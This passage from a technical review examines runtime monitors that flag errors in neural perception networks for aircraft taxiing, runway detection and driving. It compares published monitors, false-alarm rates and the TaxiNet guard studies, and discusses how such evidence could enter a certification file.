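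In the two-neuron network used earlier, none of the five recorded inputs turned both neurons off. With γ = 0, the monitor therefore flags the input (0.2, 0.5), which turns both off and makes the scores tie. With γ = 1, it never raises an alarm, because every possible pattern differs from a stored pattern in at most one neuron.

On handwritten digits, the network misclassified 1.19% of pictures. Converted to counts per 10,000 pictures, of which 119 were errors, the results were:

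| γ | Alarms | Alarms that were errors | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% |

A second monitor, for stop signs, had a better result, but apparently from very few alarms. With γ = 3, the network had misclassified the picture in 54.5% of alarms. The published percentages fit a sample of 240 pictures, which would mean six errors among 11 alarms.

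Cheng and colleagues argue that such a monitor is relatively easy to certify, because any pattern it reports as unseen is certain to be unseen. This is true, but the guarantee doesn't cover whether the network's answer is correct. Even with γ = 2, the network was right in two-thirds of the cases with unseen patterns.

Later variants record more than whether each neuron is on or off. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes a version that stores each neuron's lowest and highest values over the training data, much like the activation box in Prophecy's proofs. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes another that raises an alarm only when the number of neurons outside their bounds exceeds a threshold.

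### A current test on runway pictures

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor of this kind on a network that finds the runway during landing. They grouped the activations from correct detections, drew a box around each group, and rejected detections whose activations fell outside the boxes. Like Valentin and colleagues' detector, this monitor is designed to detect pictures that are "out of model scope".

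The researchers also ran two monitors that don't use activations. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the operational design domain (ODD), and the other compared four image properties, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with those of the training images. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 simulated test images. The following shares come from the published rates:

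| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of errors caught | Rejected images that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 20% | 23% | 22% |
| Image properties | 19% | 20% | 21% |
| Activations | 11% | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 41% | 48% | 24% |

Rejecting images at random would put about 20%, the network's error rate, in the last column. Only the activation monitor did clearly better. This comparison is not an entirely fair test of the ODD monitor, which is meant to keep the network within the conditions it was designed for, whether or not it would have made a mistake outside them.

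The three monitors together rejected two-fifths of the images, and the network was still wrong on 18% of those they accepted. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability remains too low for safety-critical use.

### Voting with rules for right and wrong outputs

Prophecy learns from the network's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues were the first to use it as a monitor, in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024). For each new input, the decision tree for each chosen layer casts one vote, and the majority decides. With four layers, three votes for "incorrect" raise an alarm, and a two-two tie gives "uncertain".

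Prophecy has been compared with two other tools, SelfChecker and DeepInfer. SelfChecker estimates at each layer which class the activations resemble most, and raises an alarm if that class differs from the network's output for most of the layers it uses. DeepInfer works backwards from the output to derive conditions on the input, then counts how many of them a new input violates.

Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If TP is the number of errors flagged, FP the false alarms, TN the right outputs accepted and FN the errors missed, then

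MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect monitor scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. For a network that classifies the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 with 80% accuracy, the results for SelfChecker and Prophecy were:

| Monitor | Errors caught | False alarms on right outputs | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 64% | 3% | 0.68 |
| Prophecy | 5% | 2% | 0.06 |
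| Prophecy, balanced data | 74% | 18% | 0.50 |

Prophecy's first result was poor, probably because the network made so few mistakes on its training images. Balancing the numbers of examples the network got right and wrong improved the result a lot, but also raised false alarms from 186 to 1,423.

The study also covers 29 small networks that process tables of numbers, such as credit applications. On these, DeepInfer had the highest average MCC (0.41), followed by SelfChecker (0.33) and Prophecy (0.31). This ranking is doubtful because the published counts are inconsistent. One network made 202 errors on 1,058 test cases, but the counts add up to 648 errors for DeepInfer, 538 for SelfChecker and 232 for Prophecy. DeepInfer's MCC of 0.63 on the photographs has the same problem, since its counts include 4,401 errors by a network that made 1,955.

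Pinconschi and colleagues could reproduce SelfChecker's results on its own image network, but DeepInfer's on only two of four datasets. They also had to change each tool's code before it would run on the other's type of data. An applicant who wants to rely on a published monitor should therefore plan to measure its performance again.

Speed also matters for a monitor that has to keep up with a camera. On a 48-core server, Prophecy took 26 seconds to process the 10,000 test photographs. SelfChecker took more than 22 minutes, or about 0.14 seconds per photograph, which is too slow for a camera that takes ten pictures a second.

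Gopinath and colleagues have since made Prophecy faster. The original version searched the list of extracted rules for every input. The 2025 version can instead store the decision tree and follow a single path through it, which cut checking time by about 70% on average. The two modes may sometimes disagree, because the tree also returns an answer at impure leaves, from which Prophecy extracts no rule. An applicant should measure precision and recall in the mode that will run on the aircraft.

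### Rules about the picture

A monitor can also predict failures without using neurons. *Transparent Assessment of Automated Human Detection in Aerial Images via Explainable AI* (Narteni, Mongelli and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a network that finds people in drone pictures. The researchers, from Italy's National Research Council (CNR) and the German Aerospace Center (DLR), started with 1,924 pictures of people on mostly grassy ground, taken from heights of 4 to 70 metres.

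They ran the detector on the pictures and recorded where it performed well or badly. They also calculated properties of each picture and selected those that best separated the good cases from the bad. A rule-learning program then produced if-then rules linking these properties to the detector's performance. An invented example is "if the picture is dark and noisy, detection is poor". In operation, the monitor calculates the same properties for each new picture and raises an alarm if they don't satisfy the rules for good performance.

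A drone operator can understand such a rule and perhaps act on it, for instance by waiting for better light. The monitor can also reject a picture before the detector processes it.

Narteni and colleagues report that the detector's precision and recall improved after the rules filtered out pictures associated with bad performance. An assessor should ask what share of pictures the rules removed, because discarding the hardest pictures improves the average performance of almost any detector, and the system still has to find the people in those pictures.

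Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) apply a similar idea to cars in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*. Their program found ten groups of driving images with similar conditions, such as weather, time of day and contrast. Two of the groups were associated with unreliable detection. They turned these two into readable exclusions from the operational design domain (ODD), such as clear nights on city streets at a certain brightness and contrast.

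The same rules did badly as an alarm. In a test on cases where the system dangerously missed a stopped car ahead, the monitor raised false alarms on only 3% of pictures but caught none of the misses. There were only about ten misses, and Salvi and colleagues point out that the ODD had already excluded the worst conditions. Even so, rules that help engineers decide where a system may operate can do little to catch individual failures.

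### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor catches 30% of a network's errors and raises false alarms on 1% of good frames. In 10,000 frames with 200 errors, it gives 60 true alarms and 98 false ones, so 38% of its alarms are right. If a better network makes only 10 errors in 10,000 frames, the same monitor gives 3 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so only 3% of its alarms are right.

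The monitor has not become worse. There are simply fewer errors to find, while the number of good frames that can trigger a false alarm has hardly changed. If *p* is the share of frames with errors, *r* the monitor's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate on good frames, then

share of alarms that are right = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

For half of the alarms to be right with the better network, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.03%.

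At ten frames a second, 10,000 frames take less than 17 minutes. With the better network, the crew would get a false alarm about every ten seconds and a true one about every six minutes, so they would soon stop paying attention to the alarms.

Published results can mislead in the same way, as with the extra errors in the CLIP test set. About half of the alarms from Prophecy's balanced version were right on a network with 80% accuracy. On a network with 99% accuracy, only 4% of its alarms would be right if its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same. An applicant should therefore report recall and the false-alarm rate separately, then calculate precision for the error rate expected in service.

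One way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only after several suspicious frames in a row. If false alarms occurred independently on 1% of frames, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million. The real improvement will be smaller, because successive frames from a moving camera look similar and whatever triggers one false alarm will often trigger the next.

### Where to set the threshold

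Most monitors have an adjustable threshold, such as γ or the number of neurons allowed outside their bounds. Making it stricter catches more errors and produces more false alarms. The best setting depends on how much harm a missed error or a false alarm would do.

If every true alarm prevents the harm, the monitor with 60 true and 98 false alarms is worthwhile when a missed error does more than 1.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. With 3 true and 100 false alarms, the harm ratio has to exceed 33. That ratio is easy to justify during taxi, where a false alarm may mean a needless stop, provided the crew still responds to alarms. It is harder to justify during landing, where a needless go-around carries its own risks.

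A recent driving monitor shows how steep the trade-off can be. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) summarises the activations of a network that processes laser-scanner data, over four successive frames, to try to detect when the network has missed a vehicle or person ahead.

| Share of frames with a miss that the monitor catches | False alarms on good frames |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
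| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

No setting in this table would be acceptable as an alarm to a driver. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend combining the monitor's output with other evidence instead.

They also found that the network's own confidence score did worse than guessing, probably because frames with missed objects also tend to contain many objects that are easy to detect. A monitor built only on this score would be a poor way to meet EASA's EXP-07. The best signals came from early and middle layers, whereas Prophecy and the monitor by Cheng and colleagues usually use layers near the output. The right layer seems to depend on the network and the kind of error, so engineers have to test several.

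They should also choose the threshold on one set of labelled pictures and report results on another. Cheng and colleagues report results on the same pictures they used to compare values of γ, so their figures may be slightly too good.

### Errors that network and monitor share

An activation monitor checks the network's activations, not the image itself. If a network has learned to treat the edge of the grass like the painted line, both may produce the same activations in the monitored layer, in which case the monitor will not raise an alarm.

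In Dario and colleagues' tests on noisy images, the network was wrong on 82% of images at the strongest noise level. The activation monitor caught only 6% of these errors, yet it rejected 46% of the images that the network got right. It probably missed so many errors because it checks only runways that the network has detected. If noise hides the runway and the network reports nothing, the monitor has no activations to compare with the boxes.

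The simple check of image properties rejected every image at this noise level. That made the system unavailable, but rejecting the images was right because the network was nearly always wrong.

Monitors need to draw on different sources of information. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists sensor data, contextual data, data flow, the model and its outputs as possible things to monitor. On an aircraft, a position estimate from satellite navigation could contradict the camera network's output even when every activation looks normal.

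### What should happen after an alarm

EASA's objectives EXP-05 to EXP-07 cover what a system has to monitor, but designers still have to choose how it responds to an alarm. A taxiing aircraft that stops every ten seconds is unusable, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway creates a new hazard, so stopping after every alarm is simple but impractical. Frequent alarms in an automated car could also mean frequent requests for the driver to take over.

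*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) treats "always brake and stop" as a trivial solution. Its goal is a controller that keeps the vehicle safe despite faulty perception while interfering as little as possible. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) uses redundancy to keep the system available, so prediction can continue while one component is repaired.

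A graded response would suit alarms that are often false. After one suspicious frame, the system could ignore the new estimate and briefly keep using the previous one. If the alarms persist, it could slow down and rely more on another sensor, and hand over to the pilot or stop only if that sensor also disagrees with the network. Cheng and colleagues propose a mild version, in which the program that combines several sensors gives the network's output less weight after an alarm.

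The designers also need to decide how the system should respond to an "uncertain" result. Pinconschi and colleagues counted "uncertain" as "incorrect" when they scored the tools. Doing the same in operation is cautious but adds false alarms.

### Drift and retraining

A monitor with many false alarms can still help detect gradual change. The digit monitor with γ = 2 flags about 60 of 10,000 ordinary pictures. If it started to flag 300, the pictures would probably have changed, even if most of the alarms were still false. Cheng and colleagues suggest treating frequent unseen patterns as a sign that a network needs updating.

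The update then invalidates the monitor, along with any other evidence tied to the old weights. Salvi and colleagues criticise neuron-based monitors for not taking retraining into account. Their own rules aren't based on neurons, and their program can revise them as new examples arrive. But rules about pictures also describe the failures of a particular network. If a retrained detector works well on dark pictures, an old rule about dark pictures will only cause false alarms.

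Rebuilding a monitor takes little computing time; Prophecy analysed the CIFAR-10 network in about two minutes. Collecting the evidence takes longer, because engineers need fresh labelled pictures on which the new network fails. They also have to install the network and monitor together, because an old monitor would keep producing results for a new network without any sign that the two no longer match.

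## A worked case: the network that keeps an aircraft on the centreline

Researchers from NASA, Boeing and several universities have studied TaxiNet, starting with the first activation rules and later modelling an aircraft that stops when the rules raise an alarm. Kadron and colleagues, who published the rules in 2021, attribute the network only to an "industry partner", though one of them worked at Boeing. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, which three of the same researchers co-wrote in 2023, confirms that the network is TaxiNet and names Boeing as its developer.

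### Rules for good and bad estimates

Boeing supplied two properties to check. The correctness property requires the distance estimate to be within 1.0 metre of the true value and the heading estimate to be within 5 degrees. The safety property requires the distance estimate to stay within 10 metres of zero and the heading estimate within 90 degrees of zero.

Kadron and colleagues ran 13,885 labelled pictures through the network and recorded which neurons were on in the three dense layers before the outputs. They then used Prophecy to extract rules from each layer and from all three together. With a minimum support of ten, they found 396 rules for estimates inside the correctness limits and 418 for estimates outside them.

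According to one rule, the distance estimate is within a metre of the truth if neurons 53, 33, 71, 64 and 67 of the first dense layer are all off. This rule had a support of 1,792. One of the failure rules requires neurons 53 and 20 to be on and five others to be off. Both rules start with neuron 53, in opposite states, so the decision tree probably tested that neuron first.

On 2,777 separate pictures, the best rules for correct estimates had what the researchers call "very good precision", and the best rules for failures had a precision above 70%. A precision of 70% is more impressive if fewer of all the estimates were outside the limits, but the researchers don't report that share. It may have been large, because the 2023 study measured an average error of 1.185 metres in the distance estimate, which is more than the limit.

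The support figures also overstate the evidence, because the pictures come from continuous taxi runs in which successive pictures are nearly identical. The broadest failure rule for distance covered 403 pictures, but these came from only 24 unbroken sequences. The broadest one for heading covered 558 pictures from 30 sequences, the longest of which had 65 pictures. Each rule is therefore based on a few dozen situations rather than several hundred.

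### What the heat maps suggested

Kadron and colleagues drew heat maps for the neurons in the correct rule with a support of 1,792. The maps highlighted the area between the aircraft's nose and the centreline, which experts on the system had expected the network to use. For two sequences from different scenes, the maps highlighted different parts of the picture, but both parts covered this area.

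For the failure rule, the map of one sequence highlighted a blue line, which the researchers think probably interfered with the distance estimate. The map of another highlighted nothing, which they took to mean that the picture contained no feature the network could use.

Both interpretations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test either. An empty heat map could also mean that the heat-map method failed. They could have tested the idea about the blue line by removing the line in the simulator and checking whether the estimate improved, as Fremont and colleagues did with the aircraft's shadow.

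### Proofs on a smaller network

The safety property yielded no useful rules for TaxiNet, because Boeing had programmed the network never to output more than 10 metres or 90 degrees. No picture could violate the property, so the decision tree had no violations to separate from the other cases. The property is also weaker than its name suggests, because it restricts the network's output rather than the aircraft's position. An aircraft 15 metres from the line satisfies it if the network outputs 9 metres.

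The solver Marabou could not handle TaxiNet's convolutions and activation function. Kadron and colleagues tried to train a simpler network on Boeing's pictures, but it wasn't accurate enough. They therefore did their proofs on the tiny taxiing network with 32 neurons.

They took sequences of pictures that satisfied the same rule and, for each sequence, built a box from the lowest and highest value of each pixel. Marabou checked whether the distance output could exceed 10 metres anywhere in the box while the rule's conditions held. It proved that this was impossible for 33 of 111 sequences, the longest of which had 17 pictures. With limits of 8 or 5 metres, the longest proven sequence had nine.

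Some of these proofs also worked without the rule's conditions. The rules were still useful for choosing the pictures, because the researchers obtained no proofs for random sequences. In another set of pictures, Marabou found counterexamples for 19 of 58 sequences. Engineers can examine such counterexamples to find weaknesses in the tiny network, but not in Boeing's.

### Replacing the camera and the network with a table

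A wrong estimate doesn't always matter, because the controller may correct the aircraft's course after the next picture. To find out how often errors would take the aircraft off the taxiway, the 2023 study replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities.

The researchers divided the distance from the line into five bands of 3.2 metres and the heading into three bands of about 23 degrees. They then used 11,108 of Boeing's pictures to count how often each true band led to each reported band. The results for heading were:

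| True heading | Reported as left | Reported as straight | Reported as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (2,101 pictures) | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight (7,035) | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right (1,972) | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The researchers note that the network avoids "blatant" errors such as confusing the left and right sides of the line. This is nearly true for position, with eight exceptions, but not for heading, where the network reported left in more than one in ten cases when the aircraft pointed right. When the aircraft was between 4.8 and 8 metres left of the line, the network placed it in the central band 38% of the time, which is also dangerous.

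At each step, the model of the whole system draws a reported position and heading at random from the tables, the controller chooses to go straight, left or right, and the aircraft moves to a new band. A program called PRISM calculates the probability that the aircraft gets more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. The size of the model depends on the number of bands, not the size of the network, so engineers can use this method for any network they can test on labelled pictures.

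### What the guard changed

The researchers then added a guard made of failure rules extracted from a separate set of 5,554 pictures. These rules used thresholds on neuron activations instead of whether each neuron was on or off. One rule covered 755 pictures, and the network's estimate was outside the correctness limits for all of them.

Two of this rule's eight conditions require neuron 85 to be at most −0.998 and neuron 15 to be above −0.999. TaxiNet's activation function never goes below −1, so the rule depends on differences in the third decimal place. If engineers stored the activations less precisely to save computing time on the aircraft, these differences could disappear and the rule would cover a different set of pictures.

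The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 pictures, or 17.9%. The published averages imply that the estimates for rejected pictures were wrong by about 1.7 metres and 14.6 degrees on average, so the rules did find pictures that the network handled badly. The guard's effect on the whole system was:

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the distance estimate | 1.185 m | 1.07 m |
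| Average error in the heading estimate | 7.86° | 6.39° |
| Correct distance band | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Correct heading band | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Aircraft leaves the taxiway within three moves | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Aircraft turns more than 35° within three moves | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The study shows the probabilities in the last two rows only as curves, so these figures come from calculating three moves with the full model in its appendix. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead.

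The guard roughly halved both risks, but the estimates it accepted still had average errors above 1 metre and 5 degrees, the limits for a correct estimate.

In the model, the aircraft nearly always leaves the taxiway on the right. The network often reports a straight heading as left, so the controller steers right. The network then often doesn't report that the aircraft is pointing right, so the controller doesn't correct the course. Engineers can use this finding to look for the cause of the mistaken left reports, whereas the guard only removes some of them.

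### Why the false-stop figure is too low

When the guard rejects a picture, the system takes another one, and it aborts only after ten rejections in a row. With a rejection rate of 17.9%, the probability of ten in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million for each step. The study gives a total abort probability of around one in a million and treats this as evidence that the mechanism works well.

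The calculation assumes that each picture is independent of the last, which is unrealistic for successive camera frames. In the 2021 study, the broadest failure rule for heading applied to 19 pictures in a row on average. If the guard's rejections came in runs of that length, the 1,983 rejected pictures would form about 100 runs, many long enough to stop the aircraft. The true abort rate could therefore be thousands of times higher than the calculated rate.

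Some of these stops would be justified and others false, but the study counts all aborts together.

The same assumption affects the probability of leaving the taxiway, because the model draws a new error at random after every move. But a shadow or poor light can cause the same error many times in a row, leaving the controller without a good estimate to recover with. The 2023 study also assumes that the mix of pictures in operation will match the mix in the dataset, and that errors in distance and heading are independent of each other.

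The researchers calculated confidence intervals for the results, and the guard narrowed them. But the intervals account only for the limited number of pictures, so they would be just as narrow if all the pictures came from the wrong time of day.

### Bright and dark pictures

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) tests how much lighting matters. It divides Boeing's pictures into bright and dark ones and makes a separate table for each. The network's heading band was correct for 91.25% of bright pictures but only 53.87% of dark ones.

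They then calculated the probability of an error over 40 steps, where an error again meant going more than 8 metres from the line or turning more than 35 degrees. These are worst cases for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight ahead:

| Lighting | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
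| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Random mix at every step | 30.7% |

The last row follows the approach of the 2023 study. Its figure of 30.7% is ten times too high for a bright taxi run and much too low for a dark one. An authority that saw only this figure could not tell that restricting the system to good light would remove most of the risk.

The separate tables also help explain why the aircraft tends to leave the taxiway on the right. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight ahead, the network got both values right for 964 bright pictures and wrongly reported a left heading for 44. For dark pictures, it got both right for 499 and wrongly reported a left heading for 621. These errors therefore happen mostly in poor light, and they recur as long as the light stays poor.

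Watson and colleagues advise taking the absolute probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the model of the aircraft is coarse. They also didn't include the activation guard. If the guard mostly rejects dark pictures, taking ten more pictures won't help, and a simple light sensor might reject many of the same ones.

### NASA's onboard monitor

A separate project at NASA and Boeing monitors the taxiing system without using activation rules. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) combines SYSAI, a program that finds dangerous conditions before operation, with R2U2, an onboard monitor.

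SYSAI runs the taxiing system in a flight simulator and builds a statistical model of when the system succeeds. It uses this model to choose each new test, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between success and failure. With a limit of 40 feet (about 12 metres) from the centreline, the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Earlier pictures were too dark, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's shadow was clearly visible. Runs that started left of the line succeeded more often than those that started right of it.

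The researchers also placed a black square on the camera picture to imitate dirt or an insect on the lens. In many places the square made no difference, but near the horizon and near the front wheel it could make the system fail. R2U2 uses a map of these risky areas, so it can ignore harmless dirt and react when dirt covers an area that matters. The map is also a kind of explanation, with an advantage over the heat maps for activation rules because the researchers made it by changing the picture and observing what the aircraft did.

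R2U2 can also check how long a problem lasts. One rule allows the heading output to exceed 10 degrees for less than two seconds, and another raises an alarm if a large heading error lasts more than ten seconds. Ten seconds may be too long. At 5 metres per second, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off course moves 0.87 metres sideways every second, so it would be 8 metres from the line after about nine seconds.

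If an important check fails, a switch replaces the network with a fallback, such as estimating the position from the aircraft's previous movement. The system can also stop the aircraft and contact a remote operator. He and colleagues don't report how many failures the monitor caught or how many false alarms it raised. R2U2 can read a network's internal values, so engineers could add activation rules to it. These rules might help catch wrong estimates that look normal and would pass checks on the output's size and duration.

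### Later work on the taxiing task

Recent studies mostly restrict what the controller may do when an estimate is uncertain. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) makes the network return a set of possible positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The controller may take only actions that are safe for every position in the set. If no action qualifies, the system can hand control back to a person. In a case study of an aircraft taxiing system, these restrictions could make unsafe states less likely than restrictions that assume every estimate is correct.

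Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, replace each probability in the table with a range. For example, the 2023 study treated reporting a left heading as right as impossible because the network never did so in 2,101 pictures, but a 95% confidence interval allows a rate of up to 0.18%. The controller must then choose actions that are safe enough for every value in the ranges. The version with a full guarantee was practical only for smaller models.

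These ranges account for the uncertainty from having too few pictures, but not for a large change in conditions. The heading was wrong for about 9% of bright pictures and 46% of dark ones, and no reasonable range calculated from the bright pictures would include 46%.

Other researchers avoid tables of errors. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses the controller and the aircraft to derive conditions that the network's outputs must meet to keep the aircraft safe. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a learned model of the camera pictures to verify the taxiing task. It calls emergency braking in cars the benchmark that "remains open", which suggests its researchers consider the simplified taxiing task largely solved. Neither study shows that an activation rule has the right meaning.

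### What an authority could conclude

An authority could accept from the TaxiNet studies that activation rules work on a network of realistic size, at least for finding pictures with unusually large errors. The studies would not justify approving the network or relying on the guard.

The studies are also less independent than they seem. The 2021 study used 13,885 pictures to extract rules and 2,777 to test them, while the 2023 study used 5,554 and 11,108. Both pairs add up to 16,662, so the researchers probably divided the same collection differently each time. If they divided it picture by picture, many test pictures would be almost identical to pictures used to extract the rules, and the rules would look more reliable than they are. An authority should ask for tests on whole taxi runs that were not used to extract the rules.

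Most of the pictures probably came from a simulator, since developers typically trained and tested these networks with X-Plane. A simulator helps isolate causes, but it may leave out effects that matter on a real taxiway, such as glare on wet concrete.

Results for one version of TaxiNet may not apply to another. The published versions differ in size, and He and colleagues describe a network with ReLU neurons, which the 24-layer version doesn't have. An authority would need the rules, the test results and the monitor for the exact version the aircraft will use.

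The same people extracted the rules and interpreted the heat maps, and they knew which rules predicted failures. Someone who knows that a rule predicts failures may notice a blue line and stop looking for other causes. Boeing used a better arrangement when it gave Fremont and colleagues a version of TaxiNet without describing the training pictures, so they would not know in advance where its gaps might be. An applicant could ask engineers from outside the project to interpret the heat maps without telling them which rules predict failures, then test their interpretations in the simulator.

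Gopinath and colleagues list NASA, Boeing and the FAA among the organisations that have explored Prophecy and its applications. The FAA's interest doesn't mean it has accepted the rules as evidence. Before giving the guard any credit, an authority could ask for a fairly simple experiment in which the guard is run on unbroken recordings in bright and dark conditions, to count how often it would stop the aircraft and how many of those stops would be necessary.

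## Putting explanations into a certification file

A certification file holds the plans, analyses and test results that an applicant uses to show that a design meets the certification requirements. Activation rules have no established place in it, because DO-178C predates them and EASA asks for explanation methods without naming this one. The applicant therefore has to decide what each activation rule is meant to show, and the assessor has to decide whether it does.

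### NASA's attempt to match rules to objectives

In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat went through EASA's 2021 draft guidance objective by objective and noted which NASA tools could help with each. Prophecy is one of those tools and appears several times. The objective numbers below come from that draft and may differ from those in Issue 2 of the *Concept Paper*.

| Draft objective | What the applicant has to do | What Prophecy could contribute |
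|---|---|---|
| LM-10 | Verify the trained model against its requirements | Preconditions under which a required output property provably holds |
| LM-11 | Analyse the model's robustness | Abnormal ranges and inputs that fool the network |
| IMP-02, IMP-04 | Check that conversion or optimisation has not changed the model's properties | Rules to guide the training of a smaller model |
| IMP-07 | Verify the model again after implementation | As for LM-10 |
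| EX-03-3 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the operating limits | Preconditions for NASA's onboard monitor R2U2 to check |
| SRM-01 | Judge whether explanation and learning assurance cover enough | A measure of coverage (planned) |

Most of these uses are for verification. Under explainability, Prophecy appears mainly as a source of monitors, including a module planned with Boeing that would attach a confidence measure to each TaxiNet output. This makes sense because a rule about neurons can be correct and useful for testing even if nobody understands it.

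Two of the matches are weaker than they look. For LM-10, Brat intends formal preconditions for ReLU networks, which excludes the 24-layer TaxiNet. For IMP-02 and IMP-04, Brat proposes distillation, training a small network to imitate a large one. The small network has different neurons, so a rule about neuron 53 of the large network doesn't apply to it. Engineers would have to extract new rules and compare what the two sets guarantee about the output.

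### Which evidence serves which need

The next table uses the objective numbers of Issue 2.

| Evidence | EASA need it could serve | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tested rule | Detecting remaining bias (EXP-02), if the rule groups pictures with similar errors | The cause of the errors, and a test on whole runs from other places and times |
| Proved rule | Supporting the absence of unintended behaviour (EXP-02), inside the proved region | Evidence that the output is correct there, and any evidence for pictures outside the region |
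| Named-feature rule | Strengthening the link between input and output (EXP-02) | An experiment showing that the network uses the feature |
| Monitor based on rules | Confidence and monitoring (EXP-04 to EXP-07) | False-alarm rates on unbroken recordings, and a tested response to alarms |

No row is complete on its own, and EASA's research project on approving machine learning came to a similar view of its own methods. Its summary report, *MLEAP* (Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, 2024), compares statistical tests, formal proofs and expert judgement. It finds that statistical tests scale by sampling, while proofs give stronger results but mostly for small regions. For what it calls relevance, a form of local interpretation, it recommends combining formal methods with expert judgement. An applicant could combine all three by proving a rule where possible, counting how often it holds elsewhere,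 and asking an expert what it means.

Each entry in the file should start with a claim that someone could disprove, such as "when neurons 53, 33, 71, 64 and 67 of the first dense layer are off, the distance estimate is within 1 metre in at least 95% of daylight pictures from these airports". (The neurons come from a published TaxiNet rule, but the 95% is invented.) "The network recognises the centreline" is too vague. The applicant should also record the version of the weights, the data used to find and to test the rule, and the share of all estimates that are within 1 metre. The same format would suit a car maker's safety case under ISO/PAS 8800 or UL 4600.

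The entry should also state which decision depends on the claim. If engineers use a rule only to pick pictures to look at, a false rule wastes a few hours of their time. The applicant needs much stronger evidence to use a rule to justify fewer tests or to decide when an aircraft may steer itself, because a false rule could then contribute to an accident.

### How criticality changes the case

Dmitriev and colleagues needed only reviews and tests for the level D version of their runway-sign network and did not have to explain anything inside it. Their final test set had about 150 simulated pictures and 50 real ones, plus some abnormal cases, and the network correctly detected more than 99% of the signs. Even with no failures in 200 pictures, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the network fails on less than 1.5% of such pictures. This failure rate is compatible with their requirement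 of 95% precision, but the test would be weak evidence for a network that steers.

They list several possible ways to fill the gaps in the standards from level C upward. One, which they say needs further evaluation, is to record the range of each neuron's activation on normal pictures and treat values outside it as a sign of abnormal conditions. Another is to add a second, dissimilar component so that the network can be developed to level D. An applicant who can do that may find it easier than explaining the network.

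Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, consider a level A case, which is beyond what EASA will initially accept. Their report, which the FAA sponsored but which isn't FAA policy, describes an imaginary system that aligns an aircraft with the runway centreline after touchdown. It is based on the tiny taxiing network. They organise the safety argument around three "overarching properties":

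- Intent: the written requirements correctly and completely describe what people want from the system.
- Correctness: the system meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the system that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is the hardest of these to show for a neural network, because engineers can't point to the parts that no requirement calls for. Paul and colleagues therefore list the ways the network could cause harm and require a mitigation for each. The network can't detect when it gives a wrong answer to an ordinary picture, so they add two more cameras with their own networks. The flight management system must announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

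This protection depends on the networks making different mistakes. Networks trained on the same pictures could make the same mistake, which the comparison would not reveal. Bad night-time estimates are an obvious candidate, since the published network's mean squared error is 15.7 at night and between 2.7 and 3.7 in the other conditions. An activation rule for bad night-time estimates could raise an alarm even when all three networks agree. Paul and colleagues leave open whether their arguments can include design explainability and how best to detect the network's failures in operation.

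### Explanation in the FAA's landing project

An earlier project gives an example of an explanation within a fairly full set of evidence. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a camera system that the company Daedalean developed and tested with the FAA. In March 2021, the team flew 18 approaches in Florida with FAA researchers present.

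The team explained the network by changing its input. They blurred one small square of the picture at a time and measured how far the estimated aircraft position moved. They also blurred the whole runway, or everything except the runway. In nearly all cases, blurring the runway caused much larger errors than blurring the background, which suggests that the network relied mainly on the runway. The network also responded to the horizon. The team showed results for three approaches and marked a stretch of each to examine further.

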